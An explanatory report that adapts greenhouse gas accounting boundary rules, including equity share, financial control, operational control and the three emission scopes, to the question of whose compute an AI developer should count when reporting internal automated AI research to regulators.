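# Greenhouse gas boundary rules as a model for deciding whose compute an AI developer reports

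## Why a compute figure depends on whose machines are counted

Companies that train large AI models often use machines that belong to someone else. Some rent from cloud companies, others use chips that an investor or a parent company provides, and a few share data centers with partners. A developer that has to report its compute (the computing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips available to do it) must therefore first decide which machines to count. Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have faced the same question since the early 2000s, because they lease buildings, run joint ventures and own parts of other firms. Most of them follow the GHG Protocol's rules, which can serve as a model for compute.

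### Units of compute

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes compute as a business resource, a large consumer of energy and a rough proxy for what a model can do. People measure compute in several units that do not convert neatly into one another.

The simplest unit is the chip, but AI chips differ a good deal in speed, so a raw count that mixes old and new ones means little. The H100-equivalent adjusts for this by converting the count to the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is approximate because real programs reach only part of a chip's peak speed, and that part varies between chips. Outsiders who cannot count chips sometimes use a data center's power capacity, which is the most electricity it can draw, in megawatts.

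Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts all describe a stock. The work that the stock does needs a unit with time in it, and the usual one is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. Ten thousand H100s that run day and night for 30 days do 7.2 million chip-hours of work. If they stand idle for half the month they do 3.6 million, and the stock has not changed at all. (A finer unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, in which developers usually state the size of a training run.)

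"The compute used for research" can mean the chips set aside for research on a given day or the chip-hours spent on it over a quarter. Emissions reports avoid this ambiguity because they give the tonnes of gas emitted over a year. The closest equivalent to counting chips would be counting boilers, which would not be mistaken for measuring emissions.

### Why governments and researchers want figures on automated research

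Internal automated research means AI research and development tasks that a developer's own AI systems carry out inside the company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. AI systems already do parts of each. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that at a CSET workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. It also reports that researchers often start using new models for their work before the public gets them.

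Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security in AI research and development, while Toner and colleagues include only work that improves what AI systems can do. A developer could report quite different totals from the same logs, depending on which definition a regulator had chosen.

Outsiders want the figures for two main reasons. If AI systems do more of the research, people inside the company may understand and control less of it. And if the research speeds up, everyone has less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Toner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which research inside a company accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside it. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, and some expected progress to level off well before that point. Toner and colleagues acknowledge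 that new data may not settle the disagreement, because each side interprets the data using its own assumptions about how research works. Participants still thought better indicators were worth having. As of January 2026, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish, and new transparency laws in the European Union and California did little to change that.

Automated researchers run on chips, so compute is an obvious thing to ask about. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could run many copies in parallel if it has enough compute. Among other measures, they propose tracking how compute is divided among research activities and what share of research spending goes to compute. They consider both promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by humans with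 that used for experiments designed mainly by AI. A regulator can't apply any of these measures across companies until it specifies which compute, or which spending on it, counts as the developer's.

### Two developers, one research program

Suppose developer A owns 10,000 H100s, while developer B owns none and rents 10,000 from a cloud company. For 30 days, each developer's AI systems use all of its chips around the clock to run the same experiments. If a regulator then asks both companies for the chip-hours of automated research done on machines they own, A would report 7.2 million and B would report zero.

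| | Work done | Figure under an ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, owned chips | 7.2 million chip-hours | 7.2 million chip-hours |
| Developer B, rented chips | 7.2 million chip-hours | 0 |

B has answered truthfully. Asking for a share instead of a total would not help, because B owns no compute, so the share of its owned compute that went to automated research is zero divided by zero. The cloud company owns the machines, but it conducts no AI research and may not know what its customer's jobs were for. If the regulator asked both owners and users to report the work, B's 7.2 million chip-hours would appear twice in the industry total.

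Emissions accounting can produce the same zero. *Determine Organizational Boundaries*, a short guide to the GHG Protocol's rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covers assets that a company holds under an operating lease, roughly an ordinary rental in which the owner keeps the risks of ownership. Two of the three permitted tests put 0 percent of such an asset's emissions inside the renter's boundary. Under the third, the renter counts all of them if it controls the asset. According to EPA, the tests differ most in practice on property leased this way. A company that leaves the asset outside its boundary still lists the emissions under a separate heading, but an ownership rule for compute, as in the case of B, has no such heading.

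### The GHG Protocol and its two steps

The GHG Protocol is a partnership of businesses, non-governmental organizations and governments. The World Resources Institute, a US environmental organization, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a Geneva-based coalition of companies, convened it in 1998. The partnership published the first edition of its Corporate Standard in 2001. Companies still use the revised edition, *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2004.

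The 2004 text describes the carmaker Ford's first attempt at a full inventory, the list of emissions that a company compiles under the standard. Ford's team met for several weeks and kept returning to the same questions, including how to draw boundaries and how to treat businesses that Ford bought or sold. The team had plenty of opinions but no clearly right answers. A standard can get every company to choose from the same short list of answers and say which it chose, even though it cannot make any of them the right one.

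The method has two steps:

1. The company draws its organizational boundary, the set of entities, operations and assets that it treats as its own. It picks one test for this (equity share, financial control or operational control) and applies it throughout the group.
2. The company sets its operational boundary. It identifies the sources of emissions connected with its business and sorts them into three classes, called scopes: its own sources, the energy it buys, and the rest of its value chain.

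If a company wholly owns everything it operates, as Developer A does, every test in the first step gives the same boundary. The choice of test matters for companies like B. The second step also matters for them, because it covers activity that the first step leaves outside the boundary.

The standard is voluntary on its own, but many governments and other programs require companies to report under it. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) reports that over 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or have proposed plans to adopt, IFRS S2, an international disclosure rule that requires companies to measure emissions under the Corporate Standard. A government that wanted compute figures could divide the work the same way, with one body writing the counting rules and a law specifying who must use them.

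### Five principles

The Corporate Standard is based on five principles, drawn partly from financial accounting, that guide companies where the detailed rules are ambiguous.

An inventory is relevant if it properly reflects the company's emissions and serves the people who use it to make decisions. The GHG Protocol adds that the boundary should follow the economic reality of a company's business relationships, "not merely its legal form". The ownership rule in the invented case does not meet this standard, because it follows legal title to the chips and the regulator wanted to know about research.

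Completeness means counting every source inside the chosen boundary, and disclosing and justifying anything left out. Accuracy means the figures are not systematically too high or too low, as far as anyone can judge, and have as little uncertainty as practical. The two can conflict. The Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer with nearly 2,000 shops at the time, could not get separate energy data for many shops inside shopping centers. Estimates were often inaccurate, but leaving those shops out would have made the inventory incomplete. The company first asked shops for metered data, then gave those without it a standard way to estimate from floor area, equipment and opening hours. A developer whose logs do not record whether a person or an AI system launched a job would need a similar way to estimate each one's share of compute.

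Consistency means using the same methods each year, so that a change in the figure reflects a change in the world, and documenting any change of method or boundary. Transparency means disclosing assumptions and leaving a clear audit trail, so that a third party with the same source data would reach the same result.

GHG Protocol is now revising these rules. A working draft in its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) would extend consistency to the methods used by different companies, where relevant, which a regulator comparing AI developers would need most. The 2004 text rejects any size threshold below which a company may ignore a source, because the company must measure the source to know it is small and would then gain little by ignoring it. The draft would allow exclusions of up to 1 percent in each of the first two scopes. The draft is not final. In July 2026, GHG Protocol (2026) announced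 that it would merge its corporate standards with the one published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028.

### Earlier comparisons between emissions and compute

Several writers have already compared carbon and compute. In an essay, CSET points out that accounting standards exist for money, energy and carbon emissions but not for compute, and calls on standards bodies, including ISO, to start developing them. CSET wants figures that outsiders can compare across companies, but the essay does not propose a test for deciding whose compute a shared or rented machine provides. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, offer seven principles for such standards and warn that technical ambiguities could create loopholes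 in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for large training runs, modeled on the European Union's carbon market. Developers that demonstrate stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. He addresses how to cap and price compute, but leaves open how to divide it between a developer and the company that owns the machines the developer uses.

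Two other works apply the GHG Protocol's boundaries to AI, but they measure emissions rather than compute. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) uses the operational control test and the three scopes to sort the emissions of AI chips and data centers, from manufacture to disposal. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes a common boundary for counting the emissions of AI services. The following sections apply the boundary rules to compute, which is this report's own analysis.

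### Where compute differs from emissions

The most important difference between emissions and compute is what a unit represents. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it and for whatever purpose. A chip-hour may go to answering a customer's question or to an AI system testing a new training method, and only the second is automated research. Christoph, who otherwise favors the analogy, states this limit as "Compute is not harm". Unlike an emissions total, a compute total must still be split by purpose to be informative, even after the boundary is settled.

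Companies compile emissions inventories largely to reduce emissions, but outsiders want compute figures to see what developers are doing, so a lower compute figure is not plainly better. Reporting companies may also face different pressures. Toner and colleagues note that AI companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. A developer might therefore want its automated research to look large to investors and small to a regulator.

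Idle machines need different treatment as well. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* counts idle and reserved capacity, which makes sense for emissions because manufacturing the hardware produces them and the hardware draws power even when idle. But an idle chip does no research, so it belongs in a figure for the compute a developer could use for research, not in a figure for the research done.

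Compute use is easier to measure than emissions in one respect. The Body Shop had to infer energy use from floor area, while cloud companies, as Christoph observes, already track each chip's use by the hour. It is harder to determine what the compute was used for, because usage records show how long a chip ran and for which customer, but not why. Chan and colleagues note that systems for classifying compute by use still need to be built. The developer that ran the job has most of the information such a system needs, such as who designed an experiment and which model launched it, even when another company owns the chip.

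## Equity share, financial control and operational control

The GHG Protocol's 2004 standard offers three tests for drawing an organizational boundary. They can give very different answers, as the example of two invented companies, Alder and Birch, shows.

Alder wholly owns and runs a brickworks. The two companies also jointly own a glassworks and a steelworks. At each, the majority owner leaves the daily running to the other company but still includes the plant in its accounts as a subsidiary, a business it controls.

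| Plant | Yearly emissions | Alder owns | Birch owns | Subsidiary of | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickworks | 1,000 tonnes | 100% | 0% | Alder | Alder |
| Glassworks | 2,000 tonnes | 60% | 40% | Alder | Birch |
| Steelworks | 4,000 tonnes | 40% | 60% | Birch | Alder |

### Equity share

Under equity share, a company counts a part of each operation's emissions equal to its economic interest in the operation, meaning its rights to the risks and rewards. If $q_i$ is the quantity that operation $i$ emits and $s_i$ is the fraction the company owns, its total is

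$$E = \sum_i s_i q_i$$

Alder's total is 1.0 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 4,000, or 3,800 tonnes.

If a company owns an operation through a subsidiary, it multiplies the ownership percentages along the chain. In the 2004 standard's example, a chemicals group called Holland Industries holds 83 percent of Holland America, which holds 50 percent of a venture called BGB. Holland Industries therefore counts 41.5 percent of BGB's emissions.

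A company usually counts emissions in proportion to its ownership percentage, but economic substance overrides that percentage where the two differ. If a contract gave Alder 75 percent of the glassworks' profits and losses, Alder would count 75 percent of the emissions even though it owns 60 percent of the shares. A company counts no emissions from a stake too small to give it control or significant influence over the business.

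The argument for equity share is that a company that profits from an activity should take responsibility for a matching share of the emissions. Equity share also gives the fullest picture of a company's possible liabilities, since a minority shareholder may have to pay for part of a venture's emissions. The oil company BP reported this way at the time of the 2004 standard and kept its boundary close to that of its financial accounts.

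For facilities that it partly owned but did not run, BP had to get emissions data from the operator or calculate them from the operator's activity records. Collecting such data takes time and money, and the company ends up reporting emissions that its managers can't reduce.

Another drawback of equity share is that it can split one venture's compute across several reports. If four companies each owned a quarter of a venture doing automated research, each would report a quarter of the chip-hours. A regulator that wanted to know whether anyone was running a very large research program would have to find all four reports and add them up.

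### Financial control

A company has financial control over an operation if it can set both financial and operating policy there in order to profit from what the operation does. It then counts all of the emissions, whatever its percentage stake, and it counts none from operations where it lacks such control:

$$F = \sum_i f_i q_i$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the company has financial control and 0 if it does not. If partners hold financial control jointly, each counts its equity share instead. Alder counts the whole brickworks and the whole glassworks, for a total of 3,000 tonnes.

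According to Deloitte's guide *2.3 Control Approach*, either of two conditions is enough to show that a company has financial control of an operation. The company may hold the majority of the risks and rewards of the operation's assets, or it may consolidate the operation, which means adding all of its income, costs, assets and debts to the company's own financial statements. Usually both are true, but Deloitte notes that a company can have financial control over certain special-purpose entities that accounting rules do not require it to consolidate. A company can also have financial control with a stake below 50 percent. GHG Protocol tells companies to consider potential voting rights too, both their own and those of other parties.

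This test is meant to make the emissions inventory cover the same businesses as the financial accounts. An investor can then compare a company's emissions with its revenue, and an auditor can start from the list of subsidiaries when checking that the inventory is complete.

The boundary also depends on accounting rules. Deloitte points out that the definition of joint control may change when a company switches from US to international accounting rules, which can move a venture's emissions across the boundary even though nothing has changed at the venture. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a July discussion among experts helping to revise the standard about investment firms that qualify for exceptions from consolidation. One member worried that emissions from the businesses these firms own would move out of the firms' main figures and into a category that readers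 examine less closely. Another observed that a company using financial control may not have direct access to the underlying activity data. Alder would be in this position at the glassworks, because Birch keeps the fuel records.

### Operational control

Operational control depends on who runs the place. A company has it if the company or one of its subsidiaries has full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies at the operation. As with financial control, it counts everything or nothing:

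$$O = \sum_i o_i q_i$$

with $o_i$ equal to 1 where the company has operational control and 0 elsewhere. Alder runs the brickworks and the steelworks, so it reports 5,000 tonnes.

At an industrial site, it is often easy to show who has operational control, because the company that holds the operating license nearly always has the required authority. It does not need authority over every decision, so it still has operational control even though a large capital investment will probably need the approval of all the partners.

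Operational control doesn't depend on the size of the operator's stake. Deloitte gives the example of a general partner that runs a partnership and counts 100 percent of its emissions, despite holding only a 1 percent economic interest. A company can also have operational control with no stake at all, through a contract or a lease. Deloitte would assess a tenant's control by checking how much say the tenant has over the building's energy sources, efficiency measures and maintenance schedule. For a joint project between two companies, it would look at whether the agreement lets one of them introduce its own operating policies.

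The operational control test assigns emissions to the company best placed to change them. Managers can answer for what they run, and they have better access to the data. GHG Protocol expected governments to prefer this test as well, because the duty to comply with environmental law generally falls on the operator. The oil company Shell used it at the time. It ran some ventures in which it owned less than half, and held a majority in others whose operations it could not control, for example because a minority partner had a board veto. According to EPA, operational control is now the most common of the three approaches, partly because it fits what organizations feel responsible for.

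The operational control approach has two weaknesses that matter for compute. A company may struggle to prove that its list of operations is complete, because its accounts contain no matching list. And if a jointly controlled venture sets its own operating policies, none of the partners has operational control, so the venture's emissions go unreported unless it publishes its own report.

### How a free choice harms comparison

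The same two companies, with the same three plants, can produce any of these figures:

| Approach | Alder | Birch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 3,800 tonnes | 3,200 tonnes | 7,000 tonnes |
| Financial control | 3,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes | 7,000 tonnes |
| Operational control | 5,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | 7,000 tonnes |

Alder reports lower emissions than Birch under financial control, but two and a half times as much as Birch under operational control. If both companies use the same approach, their figures add up to the 7,000 tonnes that the plants emit.

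If each company picks the approach that gives it the lowest number, Alder chooses financial control and reports 3,000 tonnes, and Birch chooses operational control and reports 2,000, for a total of 5,000 tonnes. Both reports include the glassworks, and neither includes the steelworks, the largest of the three sources. If each company instead picked the approach that gave it the highest number, the total would be 9,000 tonnes, with the steelworks counted twice and the glassworks missing.

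Companies must disclose which approach they use, but a reader cannot convert a total from one approach to another with that information alone. Restating Alder's 3,000 tonnes under operational control would require each plant's emissions and the terms of each contract, which a company total does not include.

The 2004 edition of the GHG Protocol considered double counting tolerable in voluntary public reports if companies disclosed their approach, but not in emissions trading or in certain mandatory programs. It encouraged companies to calculate their emissions under both equity share and one of the control approaches, though it newly allowed them to report under a single approach. It did not recommend a particular approach for voluntary public reports, on the grounds that companies have different goals.

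The choice between financial and operational control matters more if the two tests often give different results. GHG Protocol judged that they give the same result in most cases, and named the oil and gas industry, with its complex ownership, as a notable exception. Deloitte gives an example of a group with stakes in four joint ventures, where the results differ for every venture. The group counts 50, 100, 0 and 100 percent of the four ventures' emissions under financial control, and 100, 0, 100 and 0 percent under operational control. Deloitte built the example to show the differences, so it does not indicate how common they are.

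AI developers probably resemble oil and gas companies more than typical emissions reporters, because they so often use other companies' machines. Letting developers choose their approach would therefore distort compute figures more than the same choice distorts most emissions figures, and a developer could easily use that choice to make its automated research look small.

### The draft revision

GHG Protocol has been working on these rules through a technical working group since 2024. Its draft package on consolidation, published in December 2025, narrows the choice among equity share, financial control and operational control but does not eliminate it.

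Equity share would be dropped. Only 2 percent of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 through CDP, a large voluntary disclosure platform, had used it. The loss of information would also be limited, because companies would have to report, under a separate heading for investments, their percentage share of emissions from businesses they partly own but do not control.

Financial control would become the recommended approach, with a new definition. A company would have financial control over a business if it consolidates that business in its financial statements, under whichever accounting standard it already uses. The working group had considered adopting one accounting standard's rules for everybody, or writing the requirements of several into the text. It preferred to rely on each company's accounts so that the definition would not go out of date whenever accounting rules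 changed. For a consolidated business with outside shareholders, the company should also show how the emissions divide between its own interest and theirs. Alder would include all 2,000 tonnes from the glassworks and show the split as 1,200 and 800.

A company could still choose operational control over financial control, but it would have to explain why, ideally after comparing what falls inside each boundary.

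The last part of the package is a recommendation that companies using financial control publish a separate figure for emissions under their operational control but not their financial control. Alder would report a total of 3,000 tonnes and, separately, 4,000 tonnes from the steelworks, which would not be included in the total.

The condition attached to this recommendation has caused some disagreement. In the December draft, companies should give the separate figure when financial control "fails" to represent their emissions fairly or sufficiently (the drafters had not settled the wording). By July 2026, the text had changed so that companies should give the figure if it enables a "fair representation" of their emissions. In an indicative poll at the working group's meeting that month, 22 of 41 members fully supported the new text, 7 supported it with minor edits, 7 opposed it and 5 abstained.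 GHG Protocol planned to combine the poll with a follow-up survey.

According to GHG Protocol minutes, one member objected that people could read "enabling a fair representation" as a subjective judgment, and thought the earlier test was clearer, more objective and easier to audit. Others found the whole package hard to navigate, and one suggested a decision tree.

The objection has merit, but going back to the old wording would not fully answer it. To check whether financial control "fails" to give a fair picture, an auditor would still have to decide what a fair picture is, as under the new wording. A numerical trigger would remove most of the judgment, for instance by requiring companies to publish the separate figure whenever it exceeds 5 percent of their total.

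Under financial control, the present rules leave ordinary rentals outside a company's boundary, so Developer B, the invented company that rents all 10,000 of its chips, would typically report a total of zero. The compute for its entire research program would appear only in the separate figure, which B would publish only if it judged that fairness called for it. A regulator that borrowed the package for compute would need to make the separate figure compulsory or start from operational control instead.

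### Timetable and existing reporting rules

The December 2025 document scheduled a public consultation for mid-2026 and a final standard by the end of 2027. GHG Protocol now reports that the joint standard with ISO has delayed the consultation to the second quarter of 2027 and publication to late 2028, and that the governing bodies of both organizations have approved the change.

The delay comes mainly from fitting ISO's procedures into the process, and the schedule could slip further. GHG Protocol has not decided whether to test the draft with companies first, and testing would add time. The responsible ISO committee must also approve the text, by a two-thirds majority of its permanent members and with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Anyone who writes compute rules before late 2028 can borrow ideas from the draft but can't cite it as settled practice.

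Laws that rely on the GHG Protocol will not change automatically either. GHG Protocol summarized the main ones as they stood in December 2025. Under IFRS S1, the general standard that accompanies IFRS S2, a sustainability report should cover the same group of businesses as the financial statements. IFRS S2 then lets companies measure emissions by equity share or by either form of control. The European Union's climate disclosure standard, ESRS E1, requires financial control. Its original text also calls for a separate figure for operations that the company controls operationally but does not consolidate, similar to the one in the GHG Protocol draft. ESRS E1 was being revised at the time, and its boundary rules were expected to change.

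The accounting firm KPMG notes that the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes IFRS S2, and the European Commission would each have to consider whether and when to adopt the revised standard. Companies reporting under IFRS S2 could therefore keep using equity share for some time after GHG Protocol drops it.

### The draft definition of operational control

Companies told GHG Protocol that the 2004 definition of operational control was ambiguous. "Full authority" is hard to establish when several parties share decisions, and "operating policies" could cover anything from fuel purchasing to the dress code. The working group decided to rewrite the definition and allow some judgment in applying it.

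Under GHG Protocol's December draft, a company has operational control of an operation if it has, directly or indirectly, the "power or practical ability" to direct or implement the operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect its emissions. Legal ownership and formal authority are not decisive. The definition covers contractual arrangements as well as businesses and sites. If several parties are involved, the draft assigns operational control to the one with the greatest power or practical ability.

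The 2004 definition of operational control concerned authority over operating policies in general, an idea with roots in health and safety reporting. The draft focuses on the decisions that determine emissions, because the working group wanted control to mean the ability to affect the emissions a company reports.

One of the two remaining difficulties is that the draft definition uses "power or practical ability", while the accompanying summary uses "power and practical ability". Suppose Alder has a contractual right to overrule Birch at the glassworks but no staff there who could do so. Alder would not qualify under the "and" wording, but under the "or" wording both Alder and Birch could qualify, and the rule about the greatest power would be needed to choose between them.

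Another question is how to rank different kinds of power. The emissions of a glassworks depend on how its operator runs the furnace and on whether the furnace burns gas or uses electricity. If Birch makes the daily decisions and Alder decides when to replace the furnace, it is unclear who has the most power over emissions. In July, one working group member suggested that clearer guidance on operational control would reduce underreporting more than further add-ons would, especially for cases where a company can delegate operational responsibilities.

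### Research control

The draft definition is easy to adapt to compute because it specifies the outcome that control should affect, which is emissions. If research replaces emissions, a company has "research control" over a machine when it has, directly or indirectly, the power or practical ability to decide which research jobs run on it, whoever owns the machine. If several companies have some of that power, the one with the most has research control. The term is coined for this comparison and does not come from the GHG Protocol.

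Under this test, Developer B has research control over the 10,000 chips it rents, so it reports 7.2 million chip-hours of automated research, the same as Developer A, which owns its chips. An ownership rule gave Developer B a false total of zero. The cloud company reports none of these chip-hours, so the work is not counted twice.

It also sends the request to the company most likely to hold the job records, much as operational control assigns emissions to the operator that has the data.

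Research control is narrower in one respect than the operational control it replaces. The draft's test covers an operation's policies and activities broadly, with extra weight on those that affect emissions, whereas research control depends on a single decision. The cloud company that supplies B chooses the electricity source, runs the cooling and replaces failed chips, so it may well have operational control for emissions purposes while B has research control over the same machines. Both can be true because the two figures measure different things, but a developer can't simply reuse the boundary from its emissions report.

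The all-or-nothing rule works badly for a whole computing cluster. A steelworks normally has one operator at a time, and its emissions are hard to divide between the customers whose steel it makes, but a cluster's compute is easy to divide between the developers who use it. If B used 6,000 of the 10,000 chips and another developer used 4,000, the rule about the greatest power could assign the whole cluster to B and nothing to the other developer. The rule would work better if applied to a block of chips over a stated period, because one company usually chooses the jobs within each block, so counting 100 percent or nothing gives a sensible result.

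Priority rights raise a related problem. Suppose the cloud company may take back 2,000 of B's chips at an hour's notice, and B runs experiments on them in the meantime. B should count those chip-hours in a figure for work done, because B chose the jobs that ran. It is less clear that B should include the chips in a figure for the stock available for research, since the cloud company can decide what runs on them tomorrow. A reporting rule would have to settle the two cases separately.

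Some kinds of influence should not count as research control. An investor that sets a developer's annual computing budget affects how much research happens but does not choose the experiments. A cloud company that forbids certain uses of its machines is in much the same position. Similarly, under the 2004 standard, an operator keeps operational control even if it needs its partners' approval for large capital investments. But if a partner had to approve each experiment before it ran, the two companies would need to establish whose decision governs.

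The words "directly or indirectly" matter more for compute than for emissions. In internal automated research, an AI system may choose the next experiment and start it with no person involved. Only companies file reports, so the chip-hours must be assigned to one, and the natural candidate is the company that set the system's task and can stop or redirect it. The same words help prevent a developer from avoiding reporting by delegating. A developer might hire a small research firm to select the jobs on its machines and then claim that the firm has research control. If the developer can tell the firm what to work on, it still has the practical ability to decide which jobs run, whatever the contract calls the arrangement.

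Research control also depends on what counts as research, and existing definitions differ on whether safety work does. The boundary will be more stable if it depends on whether the developer could choose to use a chip for research, with actual use considered later. A chip that served customers all month would be inside the boundary if the developer could have run research on it instead. Chip-hours are then split by purpose, and only those used for research enter the research figure. A chip that a contract reserves for a partner's customers would stay outside the boundary because the developer could not have chosen to run research on it.

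If the unit is a block of chip-hours, the substitution keeps the main feature of operational control, that the company able to change the outcome reports it. It also keeps one of the weaknesses of operational control. GHG Protocol warned in 2004 that companies using this approach would find it hard to show that they had left nothing out. AI developers can show this somewhat more easily, because cloud invoices and the logs of job-scheduling software record most of the machines they use. Those records could still miss capacity that a partner lends for free and schedules through its own software.

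## Scopes 1, 2 and 3 and their equivalents for compute

After drawing its organizational boundary, a company sorts its emissions into three scopes. A bakery, for example, might own its building, ovens and delivery vans.

Scope 1 covers direct emissions, which come from sources the company owns or controls. For the bakery, these are the emissions from burning gas in its ovens and diesel in its vans. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy the company buys and uses, mostly electricity but also steam, heating and cooling. These emissions are indirect because they occur at somebody else's power station. Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, such as those from wheat farming, flour milling and customers' trips to the shop.

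The organizational boundary determines which scope a source falls into. Suppose the bakery gets its vans on an ordinary rental instead of buying them. Under operational control, the diesel stays in scope 1 because the bakery still runs the vans. Under financial control, the vans fall outside its boundary and the diesel moves to scope 3. Electricity in a rented shop can move from scope 2 to scope 3 in the same way. The 2004 standard makes scope 3 optional, so a bakery that chose financial control could leave the diesel out of its report.

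### One tonne in several reports

The 2004 standard, which WBCSD published with the World Resources Institute, gives an example in which a power plant releases 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide while generating 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. A trader buys all the electricity and sells it to a utility, which loses 5 megawatt-hours in its power lines and delivers the other 95 to the company that uses it.

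| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Optional information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 20 t | | | |
| Trader | | | | 20 t |
| Utility | | 1 t | 19 t | |
| End user | | 19 t | 1 t | |

The plant released 20 tonnes, but the four reports add up to 80. The overlap is deliberate, so that the generator and the end user each report emissions they can help reduce, the generator by changing its fuel and the end user by using less electricity. The generator may not subtract the emissions from electricity it sells. If it could, a company that burned coal only to sell electricity would report almost no emissions.

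A reader can add up different companies' scope 1 figures, or their scope 2 figures, without double counting, as long as every company uses the same test to draw its boundary. Adding one company's scope 1 to another's scope 2 can count the same tonnes twice. Scope 3 figures can overlap even with each other. The column adds up to 20 here, but a miller and a bakery that both depend on the same hired truck may each count its trip.

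### Two figures for the same electricity

Electricity from all the plants on a grid mixes, so nobody can trace the power a building uses to a particular plant. Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has therefore required companies that have contractual information about their power to report two scope 2 figures.

The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grid that physically supplied the power. If a company uses $c_g$ megawatt-hours on grid $g$, and that grid emits $e_g$ tonnes per megawatt-hour on average, the figure is

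$$L = \sum_g c_g e_g$$

The market-based figure uses the contracts that the buyer signed. If contract $k$ covers $m_k$ megawatt-hours from a source that emits $e_k$ tonnes per megawatt-hour, and $u$ megawatt-hours have no contract behind them, it is

$$M = \sum_k m_k e_k + u r$$

Here $r$ is the residual mix, the emission rate of power that no buyer has claimed. It is usually higher than the grid average because buyers have already claimed much of the clean power.

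Suppose an office uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that averages 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 400 tonnes. If it has contracts with a wind farm for 700 megawatt-hours and the residual mix is 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its market-based figure is 300 × 0.5, or 150 tonnes. The office could bring the market-based figure to zero by contracting for the remaining 300 megawatt-hours, without using any less electricity.

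### The dispute over hourly matching

Critics of the market-based figure object mainly to its timing. Suppose a data center uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour and buys the output of a solar farm that produces 20 megawatt-hours an hour for twelve hours a day and nothing for the other twelve. Production and use both come to 240 megawatt-hours a day, so with annual matching the company can claim to run entirely on solar power. With hourly matching it could claim solar power for only half its use, because the daytime surplus would no longer offset the power it takes from the grid at night.

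The GHG Protocol proposed requiring large organizations to match their electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour, with exemptions for most others. Companies would also have to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to where they use it. A company with unmatched consumption and no residual mix to apply would have to assume that the unmatched power came from fossil fuels.

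The consultation on these changes ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both hourly matching and the delivery rule as proposed. According to OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026), 70 percent of the 909 respondents who addressed hourly matching gave it little or no support, and only 12 percent of companies favored it. The delivery rule did better, and more civil society groups, government institutions, academics and consultants supported it than took any other position.

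Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 percent of respondents, and many of them would have to follow the new rules or help clients do so. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 70 percent of responses came from Europe and North America. The result is good evidence of what electricity buyers will accept, but much weaker evidence of which method better describes their emissions.

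Large buyers don't all agree either. pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) describes Google as a strong supporter of matching by time and place. Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying energy, told the magazine that most markets cannot yet support such rules at scale and that most of his clients lack the staff to follow them. He fears the rules would lead companies to sign fewer of the long-term contracts that help finance wind and solar farms.

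Supporters and opponents of strict matching both say they want more clean power, but they expect different rules to produce it. Opponents want to keep the barriers to buying it low so that many companies take part. Supporters think making a claim should take enough effort to direct money toward clean power at the hours and places where it is scarce. Some would go further and allow claims only for newer projects. The proposal combined strict rules with broad exemptions, and GHG Protocol acknowledges that the proposal may not fully satisfy either side.

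In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches, which reflect different views of how buying electricity reduces emissions. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* reports that the working group planned to meet in September to reconcile the comments. Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard. This is consistent with the poor result for hourly matching, since respondents can want stricter rules but reject the ones proposed. The revised scope 2 text is due to join the joint draft with ISO in 2027, and the board has yet to decide whether any of it needs a second consultation of its own.

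There is more agreement on protecting existing contracts. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, describe support for this as nearly universal. Hourly data may also reach the public through the Science Based Targets initiative, which validates companies' climate targets. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, reports that the initiative will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour.

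### Physical, contractual and impact statements

A related proposal would stop asking one total to serve several purposes. Companies would publish three separate statements:

- physical emissions from their operations and value chains
- market-based emissions, which reflect contracts and certificates
- the effect of their actions on emissions, compared with what would have happened otherwise

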